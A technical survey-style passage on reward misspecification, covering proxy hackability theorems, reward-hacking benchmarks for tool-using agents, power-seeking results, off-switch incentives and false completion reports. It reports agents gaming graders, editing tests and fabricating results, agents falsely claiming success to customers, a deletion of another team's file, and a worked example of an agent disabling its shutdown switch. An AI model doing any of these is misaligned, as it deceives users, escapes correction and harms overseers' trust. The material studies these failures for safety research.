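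Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their theorem covers all stationary policies, which choose actions, possibly at random, based only on the present state. If two rewards are unhackable on the set of all such policies, then either they rank all the policies in the same order, or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant reward, but the other exception matters too because it includes doubling every reward and potential-based shaping with discounting, both of which leave the ranking unchanged.

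The argument is simplest for an agent that can also choose at random, at the start, which of two policies to follow for the whole run. If two rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Suppose another policy's value is 70% of the way from worst to best on the proxy but only 50% of the way on the task. An agent that follows the best policy with probability 0.6 and the worst with probability 0.4 scores lower than this policy on the proxy and higher on the task, so the rewards are hackable. They can be unhackable only if every policy is the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both rewards, which makes the rankings identical. The proof for stationary policies is more complicated, but it also relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state.

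Restricting the policies helps only if the restriction is severe. The theorem still holds for policies that are close to the best on the proxy and for policies that are nearly deterministic, because within either set an agent can vary its action probabilities slightly in every direction. For a finite set, such as all deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues show that any reward has another, non-constant reward that ranks the policies differently and is still unhackable with respect to it.

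*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to this result. If each policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state, these descriptions must not all lie on one straight line. When they do, as is always the case with only two policies, any two non-constant rewards rank the policies either identically or in exactly opposite orders. Even with the condition, the result guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, which may not be the one the designer has chosen.

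Skalse and colleagues' definition compares two rewards using the same sum in the same environment, so it covers only mistakes about what earns reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same test to any two ways of valuing policies, which could be two different sums. Its main subject is an agent that plans with a wrong model of its environment, for example one that is wrong about what ends the run. The paper proves that reversals are essentially unavoidable in this case too if the set of policies is large, and that a finite set no longer guarantees they can be avoided.

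None of this measures the size of the harm, since a pair of rewards is hackable even if the worst reversal loses only a thousandth of a point. A hackable proxy also need not lead to hacking in practice. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict because it also counts policies that an agent is unlikely to find, such as an agent learning to wash dishes that instead solves climate change in a way that scores badly on dishes. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

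*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes three ways to measure harm: the largest gap between proxy and true reward under any policy, the gap at the policies an optimiser reaches, and the largest fall in true reward during optimisation. Rescaling the proxy changes both gaps, so comparing them across unrelated tests means little.

### A proxy that works until somebody optimises it

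Designers usually pick a proxy reward that tracks the task under some ordinary behaviour they have in mind. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore require the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation $r$ across the states and actions that occur under a base policy, such as normal human driving. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

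This definition excludes a proxy that was never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also sets a threshold for harm, which Skalse and colleagues' definition lacks. But the threshold depends on the base policy, so an agent that slightly improves on a poor base policy does not count as hacking, even if it could have done much better.

In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' environments, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds mean shorter journey times. When they optimised average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps. This raised the average because traffic on the motorway moved freely, but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

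This could not have been predicted from the correlation, because drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good. The courier is an extreme case: if couriers normally deliver without sorting, an objective that gives a reward of 0.5 for sorting correlates perfectly with the task, since the two differ only on an action that nobody takes. An optimiser searches for high proxy scores even in situations that had no influence on the correlation.

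Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let $J$ be the true value of a policy, $\tilde J$ its proxy value, $\pi_0$ the base policy, and $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under $\pi_0$. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi)-\tilde J(\pi_0)}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the agent's mixture of states and actions has moved from the ordinary one. The theorem applies only if the agent does nothing that the base policy never does, so it gives no protection against the courier that sorts.

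For example, suppose the two rewards are equal on 999 of every 1,000 ordinary steps, +1 half the time and −1 the other half. On the remaining step, the agent takes one particular action in one particular state, which has a proxy reward of +2 and a true reward of −2. The correlation between the rewards is still 0.99. An agent that takes the rare action on 1% of its steps has a $\chi^2$ of about 0.08 and loses 0.02 standard deviations of true reward. An agent that takes it on every step has a $\chi^2$ of 999. Its proxy reward rises by two standard deviations and its true reward falls by two, which is about as far as the theorem allows.

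This suggests subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar situations from the proxy reward. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) in five environments. In the chatbot environment, a large model's scores for answers stand in for the true reward, and a smaller model's scores are the proxy. The tomato-watering robot gets extra proxy reward for standing where all the plants look watered.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy optimised alone | Proxy with penalty |
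|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Chatbot developers already penalise changes in how likely the model is to choose each action. In a longer task, the effects of small changes can add up. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the original policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in the states that the agent reaches. Their results use the best penalty strength for each environment, and finding it required the true reward, which a designer normally cannot measure.

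### Which tasks a sum can express

Designers might avoid proxies altogether if every task had a reward that expressed it exactly. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be well thought of as maximising an expected sum of rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. A reward sum can represent the preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

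- **Completeness:** any two options are comparable, even if they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
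- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

The value $u$ of a history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$ is then

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

If $\gamma(t)$ is always 1, the sum is total reward, and comparing these totals over ever longer runs also covers the long-run average. A constant factor below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a factor of 0 removes all later rewards from the sum, as the end of an episode does. The preferences determine the factors, and also the rewards up to a change of scale, so a designer whose preferences meet the conditions cannot choose the sum independently of them.

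The single-run average fails the last condition. A run with one reward of 1 and a run with two rewards of 1 both average 1, so they are equally good. If a step with zero reward is added to the start of each run, the averages become 0.5 and 0.67, so the second is now better. No assignment of rewards and discount factors to single steps can reproduce this change in ranking.

The car's goal of visiting the petrol station exactly once violates the same condition. A history with one visit is better than a history with none, but adding a visit to the start of both reverses the order. Giving the reward function a memory of past steps solves this problem, and Bowling and colleagues describe similar repairs for other goals that depend on the past. With unlimited memory, the fifth condition is unnecessary because the reward for each step can be the change in the value of the whole history so far.

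Memory does not help with a goal that violates continuity, such as Kolobov and colleagues' rule for climbing Everest, which puts success before cost. Under this rule, a low-cost success is better than a high-cost one, which is better than failure. Continuity requires some gamble between the low-cost success and failure to be exactly as good as the high-cost success, but any chance of failure, however small, makes the gamble worse. No single reward sum reproduces this ranking in all environments. In each problem, however, a large enough finite penalty for failure still led to the same best policies. Getting the best behaviour right is easier than expressing the complete ranking, and may be all a designer needs.

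### Cheating by agents that use tools

An agent that can run commands and read files may be able to reach the tests or data that determine its score. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often 13 models exploit this access when an honest solution is available. The agents process data, search logs, speed up programs and reconstruct missing records. A grader that the agents cannot access recomputes the answers, and a separate program searches the record of each run for six kinds of exploit, such as reading the grader's notes or altering a test.

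In one run, an agent had to train a statistical model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, which tested only whether the report contained three numbers and whether a model file existed. It then invented the numbers and saved an empty file. This was again a fault in what earns reward, because the checker did not test whether the agent had done the work. Thaman's six categories do not include padding, so an agent that fills its runs with needless tool calls, as the video-editing model did, could still count as honest under them.

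Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and pretraining but relied less on reinforcement learning afterwards, had a rate of 0.6%. All of their later training differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Every model's rate was higher on harder versions of the tasks that offered the same opportunities to cheat. R1-Zero reached 22.3%, and the two Claude models reached 1.8% and 1.2%, although increases that small are not statistically significant on their own.

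Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted opportunities to cheat in their environments, for example by hiding a file with the solution to a word game. The software flags an agent as soon as it opens the file, so nobody has to judge its intentions. Each trial was three games in a row. Across 12 models and 21 games, agents used a planted hack in 17.2% of trials on average. They too found more cheating on harder tasks, and a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again in later games. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends the method to 89 coding environments.

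Reward hacking was much more common in a third test. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to build models that predict numbers or labels from data. In one task, the same devices appeared in the training data and the public test data, so an agent could look up a device's past values instead of learning a general pattern. This improved the public score but failed on hidden data from new devices. Across three such tasks, judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking.

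Part of this figure reflects the definition. In half the runs, the instructions were only to improve the public score, so an agent that looked up past values was following them. But in the other half, the instructions explicitly warned against such shortcuts, and the rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. The effect varied widely between models. With the warning, GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

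Newer models differ just as much. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon, from November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the same tests, with rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

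An agent that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat more in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

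Changing the environment has worked better than warnings. Thaman repeated the experiment with the grader's files out of reach, stricter checks on each step and the tests protected from edits. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The program that counted the exploits could detect only the kinds it had rules for. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes a similar case on SWE-bench, a widely used set of software-repair tasks, where agents had read the correct repair in later versions of the same program. Blocking access to those versions and to the web substantially lowered one leading model's score, so some of its apparent skill had come from copying. Thaman expects such protection to become less effective as models find subtler exploits.

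## What a stop action does and does not settle

An agent that stops when its task is done seems preferable to one that runs forever. After stopping, it uses no more resources and has no further chance to do damage, and its owner can inspect the result before giving it another task. Total reward with a stop at the goal is meant to produce such an agent. But the argument for it depends on nobody interrupting the agent before it finishes, and on the agent being able to tell when the task is done.

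### Agents that avoid terminal states

The case for stopping is strongest when the alternative is an agent that maximises long-run average reward. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that some intermediate aims are useful for many different final goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Staying in operation is an obvious candidate, since an agent that is switched off can do little towards any goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this for agents that maximise long-run average reward.

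In their model, rewards depend only on the state. A terminal state is absorbing, but the agent still receives that state's reward at every step, as it would if it stayed in any other state. Suppose the courier can spend the rest of time in one of three places: at the shelves, on a bench, or in the terminal state "parcel delivered". The rewards per step are 0, 0.5 and 1, in some order. There are six ways to assign them, and the delivered state gets the highest reward in two. In the other four, a courier that maximises its long-run average reward never delivers. With 1,000 resting places and 1,000 different rewards, the terminal state would have the highest reward in one assignment in 1,000.

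The proof works by swapping the rewards of two states. If an assignment of rewards makes the terminal state the only best place to end up, swapping its reward with that of another state where the agent can stay gives the other state the higher reward, so stopping is no longer best. Each assignment that favours the terminal state is therefore paired with one that does not, so at most half of the assignments favour it. With a third place to stay, fewer than half do for at least some sets of rewards.

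Turner and colleagues illustrate the result with Pac-Man. They keep the game's rules but discard its usual score, and consider the best behaviour under other rewards. If a ghost is just to the left of the player, moving left leads at once to a "game over" state, which shows the final position for ever. Moving right leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open, including other final screens. For most rewards, one of those outcomes is better, so the player should avoid the ghost. The player need not stay alive for ever, though, since the best outcome might be a different "game over" screen.

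The theorem requires a finite MDP, an agent that follows an optimal policy, and a set of alternatives that contains a copy of the outcomes on the terminal side. Irregular randomness in the environment can break that symmetry. "Most" refers to the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards among the states, with each shuffle counted equally, but designers do not assign rewards at random. A designer who gives a reward of 1 per step after delivery and less everywhere else has deliberately picked one of the two favourable assignments, and the courier will deliver. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but expect rewards that avoid the problem to be hard to find.

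They also conjecture that such agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they could. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the use of instrumental convergence in arguments that advanced AI would seek power. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theorems from optimal agents to many decision procedures whose behaviour a designer can redirect by changing their settings. This answers the objection that real agents are never optimal, but it does not show how likely a designer is to choose settings that lead to power-seeking.

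### What an interruption costs

A courier that maximises total reward goes to the terminal state because it receives the reward for delivering the parcel there. After that it can receive no more reward, so switching it off does not change its total.

Before delivery, it makes a large difference. After four delivery actions, the courier has a total of −4 and is one step from a reward of 9. Suppose that a supervisor will switch it off at that point with probability $q$. Its expected total from the start is then

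$$-4+9(1-q)=5-9q.$$

If the courier can disable the switch with one extra action, at the usual reward of −1, it is certain to get a total of 4. This is better than leaving the switch alone whenever $q$ is greater than 1/9. With a 20% chance of interruption, for example, leaving the switch alone gives an expected total of 3.2, so the courier disables it. A stop action at the goal does not prevent this, because the two endings have different values.

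The courier can also have an incentive to be interrupted. If the prize is 4 and each step of waiting subtracts 1, the courier starts with an expected total of −1. An interruption before its first action would raise that to 0, so the courier would press the switch itself if it could.

An agent that maximises total reward on a task that ends is preferable in one respect, because there is a limit to how much reward it would give up to avoid being switched off. With $q=0.2$, the courier would give up no more than 1.8 to protect its prize. A courier that sorts shelves for ever at 0.5 per step has no such limit if it maximises its long-run average. Disabling the switch could take a million actions at −1 each without changing its average, while even a small chance of a permanent switch-off would lower it.

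### Checking without end

The model assumes that the courier knows when it has delivered the parcel. Real agents have to judge this from evidence, which can turn a limited task into an unlimited one.

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, uses a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Suppose the broom maximises the expected value of a score that reaches its maximum when the cauldron is full. Even if the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it can use any spare resources to raise that probability a little. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so the broom fetches more water.

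Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* makes the same point about paperclips, and *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, discusses the case of an agent told to make ten. An agent that has made exactly ten still can't rule out that it miscounted or has a false memory of making them, so it can always count again and build better counting equipment.

Whether this happens depends on what a check costs. Suppose the prize for a full cauldron is 100 and the broom is 99% sure that it has succeeded. Each check costs 0.5 and finds and repairs nine out of ten of the remaining faults. (A check that revealed a fault but did not help to repair it would leave the expected prize unchanged.)

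| Checks | Chance of success | Expected total if a check costs 0.5 | Expected total if checks are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99 | 99 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| 3 | 99.999% | 98.499 | 99.999 |

The first check raises the expected prize by 0.9, which is more than the penalty for checking, so the broom makes it. A second check would add only 0.09, which is less than the penalty, so the broom stops. If there is no penalty, one more check is always better, and the broom never stops. If it receives the prize only when it stops, it then gets nothing, even though each check raised the prize it could expect on stopping. As in the blackmailer's problem, no policy is best.

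Even with a large prize, the penalty for each check limits how many times the broom checks. With a prize of a million, the fifth check adds 0.9 to the expected reward, which is more than the penalty, but the sixth adds only 0.09, which is less, so the broom checks five times. Each tenfold increase in the prize adds one check. Discounting also limits checking if the prize comes at the end. If checks carry no penalty, the broom does best to check once at a discount factor of 0.999 and to stop without checking at 0.99.

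A penalty for each check does not make the broom stop checking under the long-run average, because no finite number of checks lowers that average. If the broom earns 1 on every step after it succeeds, it gains from checking again as long as another check could remove some doubt about whether it has succeeded.

So a penalty on effort is a good answer to endless checking, provided that the penalty covers what people care about. Soares points out that Mickey also left other things out of the broom's score. If the broom checks by pouring in another bucket, and the overflow does damage worth 10 to the floor, the first check still raises the broom's score by 0.4 but leaves Mickey worse off by 9.6.

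The cost that prevents needless checking can also make an overconfident agent stop too soon, because the agent relies on its own estimate of success. Suppose the broom is 99.9% sure it has succeeded, but brooms in its position succeed only 60% of the time. The broom estimates that a check is worth 0.09, less than the cost, so it stops. The check would actually be worth 36.

### Stopping too soon and reporting false success

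*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) formally defines both faults for language-model agents. A "termination miss" occurs when an agent has produced its final answer but keeps reasoning or calling tools. "Premature termination" occurs when an agent stops before it has met the requirements for ending. The definition of a termination miss does not include cost, so it could also cover a check that was worth making.

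These faults are more common in some kinds of agent than in others. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of seven popular systems of cooperating language-model agents into 14 types. In the October 2025 version, repeated steps made up 15.7% of the failures, missed stopping conditions 12.4%, incorrect verification 9.1% and premature termination 6.2%. Missing a stopping condition was thus about twice as common as stopping too soon. These are shares of all recorded failures, not of runs, and the models tested are now old.

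Repetition is also an unreliable sign that something has gone wrong. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same classification to agents that carry out investigations. In its results, Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Some repetition seems to be a normal part of exploring. Incorrect verification separated the two groups much better, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

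*When to Use Subagents* (2026) compares teams of agents with single agents. On tasks whose steps depend heavily on one another, such as building software from the command line, teams were more likely to get stuck with agents waiting for each other. On tasks with fewer dependencies, such as writing research reports, single agents more often stopped before finishing. The proposed explanation is that a single agent loses track of the remaining work as its record of the run grows.

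An agent that stops too soon may also report that it has succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for this in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight families of models. In one kind of case, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has changed a booking and paid a refund, but the database contains neither. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations. In 616 of them (35.6% of the failures and about 6% of all conversations), the final message claimed success. In another 753, the agent admitted that it could not complete the task, and the rest were unclear.

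Advani sorted the messages by their wording, and human readers agreed with the classification in 91.5% of a sample of 200. False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that a second party who can see the result is a good safeguard, although the telecom tasks may differ in other ways.

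A second language model that only reads the conversation is a much weaker safeguard. Advani asked five models to judge whether the agent had completed its task, using several sets of instructions. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges took confident closing language as evidence of completion. A simple statistical model based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen.

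Developers often use such judges to decide whether an agent has earned its reward, so the test of completion is also a proxy. If confident wording raises the chance of passing, an agent that maximises total reward has a reason to stop early and write a confident message, and the stop action makes that easy.

### Reaching the goal and knowing it

Most tests give a single score for both completing a task and recognising that it is complete. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately for 20 models in 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. The agent saw only pictures from its own position and received no signal that an action had worked. It had to end each episode with a report on the state of the task, such as "success" or "the lamp is on". Software compared the report with the true state of the house.

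| Model | Goal state reached | Reached and correctly reported | Main fault at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | False report (24.6%) |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | False report (37.2%) |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | No report (66.1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | False report (69.9%) |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal almost equally often, but Doubao scored more than twice as high because it usually reported what it had done. InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes and failed to report in 201 of them, mostly wandering around the house until it ran out of steps. When models did report correctly, they did so within about two steps of reaching the goal, so they typically failed by never reporting rather than by reporting late.

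Claude Sonnet 4 also had only a small gap between reaching the goal and reporting it, but this was because it reported success so readily that it seldom missed one. Most of its reports were false. Across the ten models the paper analyses most closely, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress. Chen, Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the models misjudged the situation or reported success to end the task.

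Telling the agents when their path was blocked or an object was out of reach helped those that already reported well. Gemini's rate of correctly reported success rose by 13 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4, this feedback cut false reports by 23 points but also raised episodes without any report by 8.5, and correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9.

Newer models still make false claims of success. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents control a robot arm by writing programs, and they end an attempt by calling "done" and stating whether they succeeded. An agent using the model Astra called "done" in 72 of 75 attempts, and two set-ups using Opus did so in 63 and 54. The three wrongly claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts, respectively. The form of the signal matters too. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes runs in which agents had to mark their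 progress explicitly. Of these, 1.6% ended because an agent declared completion too early, and 22.7% ended because a marker was missing.

One remedy is to make the agent show evidence before it may stop. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tests such a rule on 22 tasks, starting some runs from a point where the work was incomplete but could still be finished. The agent stopped too soon in 40 of 66 such runs without the rule and in none with it. On kinds of fault that the designers had not used in development, it stopped too soon in 6 of 18 runs without the rule and in none of 18 with it, although the number of properly completed runs hardly changed, from 30 to 31 of 36. The rule also makes the agent do more checking, which is worthwhile as long as somebody has decided how much evidence is enough.

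### Indifference to interruption

The courier still has a reason to disable the switch. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes changing the reward so that the agent gains nothing by influencing a particular event, such as an interruption.

Their example is a robot at a concert that gives wristbands to adults and later serves drinks to people who wear them. It loses reward for mistakes with the wristbands, but human staff check only 1% of visitors. If the robot adds up the rewards from both jobs, it gives everybody a wristband so it can serve more drinks. Its expected reward is then 0.99 per visitor, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

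A simple method replaces the agent's whole reward with a constant whenever the event occurs. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent then behaves as if the event were impossible, because its actions cannot affect its reward if the event occurs. The proof assumes that the agent cannot change the probability of the event, but a courier that can reach the switch can. The courier will disable the switch if its total after an interruption is fixed at 0, and press the switch if that total is fixed at 9.

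For such cases they add a corrective reward at the moment of the change. It equals the reward the agent could still have expected under the old objective, minus the reward it expects under the new one. The courier expects no reward after a switch-off, so its correction is 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, depending on how many delivery actions it has completed. Its total is 5 no matter when the interruption comes, and using an action to disable the switch would reduce that to 4. In the concert example, the correction cancels whatever the robot would gain from extra wristbands.

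The payment has to match the agent's own estimate of what it would earn by carrying on. Suppose the designer pays 9 for an interruption before the last action, but the courier thinks this action has only a 50% chance of earning the prize and that a failure ends the run. The courier expects $-1+5=4$ from carrying on, so it would rather be interrupted. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require all the calculations to use the agent's model of the world, even where that model is wrong.

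An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the switch working. Soares notes that giving the agent the same expected score whether or not somebody presses the switch is equivalent to having it assume that nobody ever will. The agent won't tamper with the switch on purpose, but it may delete the switch's code as useless, or build other agents that ignore the switch. If the cable to the courier's switch lies across the shortest route and walking round it takes one more action, the courier will cut the cable.

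Soares wanted a method that lets operators switch the agent's objective, gives the agent no incentive to control their choice, and still makes it protect their ability to choose. In 2017, Soares knew of no method that did all three. The corrective reward is fragile for a related reason. Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it from its own program. They suggest making the correction slightly incomplete, so that the agent gains a little by keeping it.

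Indifference also gives an agent no way to tell when its task is done. It makes endless checking less dangerous, because people can end the run without resistance, but somebody has to notice that the run should end.

### A target instead of a maximum

The broom checks its work because it maximises its expected total reward. An agent that only needs its expected total to reach a target doesn't have that reason to keep checking. If the target is 99 and the broom is 99% sure of a prize of 100, its expected total already meets the target, so it can stop even if further checks carry no penalty.

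The agent has to aim for the target instead of maximising. Asking for exactly ten paperclips does not achieve this if the agent still maximises the probability that there are exactly ten. Setting a minimum probability of success does not achieve it either. An agent that must be at least 95% sure of success may still choose the plan that makes it 99.9999% sure, since that plan also meets the requirement.

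An exact target is mathematically easy to hit. Let $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent can achieve. For any target $E$ between them, it can follow the maximising policy with probability

$$p=\frac{E-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}$$

and the minimising policy otherwise. The result can be absurd. Suppose that Mickey wants 20 litres in the cauldron and that the broom can make up to 100 trips with a three-litre bucket. It could pour in 300 litres one time in 15 and nothing the rest of the time, which averages 20.

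A better method sets a new target after every step. The agent works out which expected totals it could still reach after each action and picks an action that keeps the target reachable. It chooses at random only if every action would overshoot or fall short. With this method, the broom makes six trips, for 18 litres, and a seventh with probability 2/3, so the average is again 20 litres. This method also hits the target exactly on average if the agent's model of the world is correct and the run has a limited length.

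It removes the pressure to eliminate every doubt. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a leak will empty the cauldron. The broom can restore its average by raising the probability of the seventh trip from 0.67 to 0.73, without investigating the leak. Mickey may want that, but he might have preferred that the broom investigate. If the target is instead a success probability of exactly 95%, and the broom's ordinary method works 99% of the time, the broom has to make failure more likely. A range such as 95% to 99.9% avoids this and still excludes the most extreme plans.

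Setting a target also does not correct faults in what earns reward. If sorting shelves earns 0.5 each time and the courier has a stop action, it can meet a target of 5 by delivering the parcel, or by sorting ten times and stopping without delivering it.
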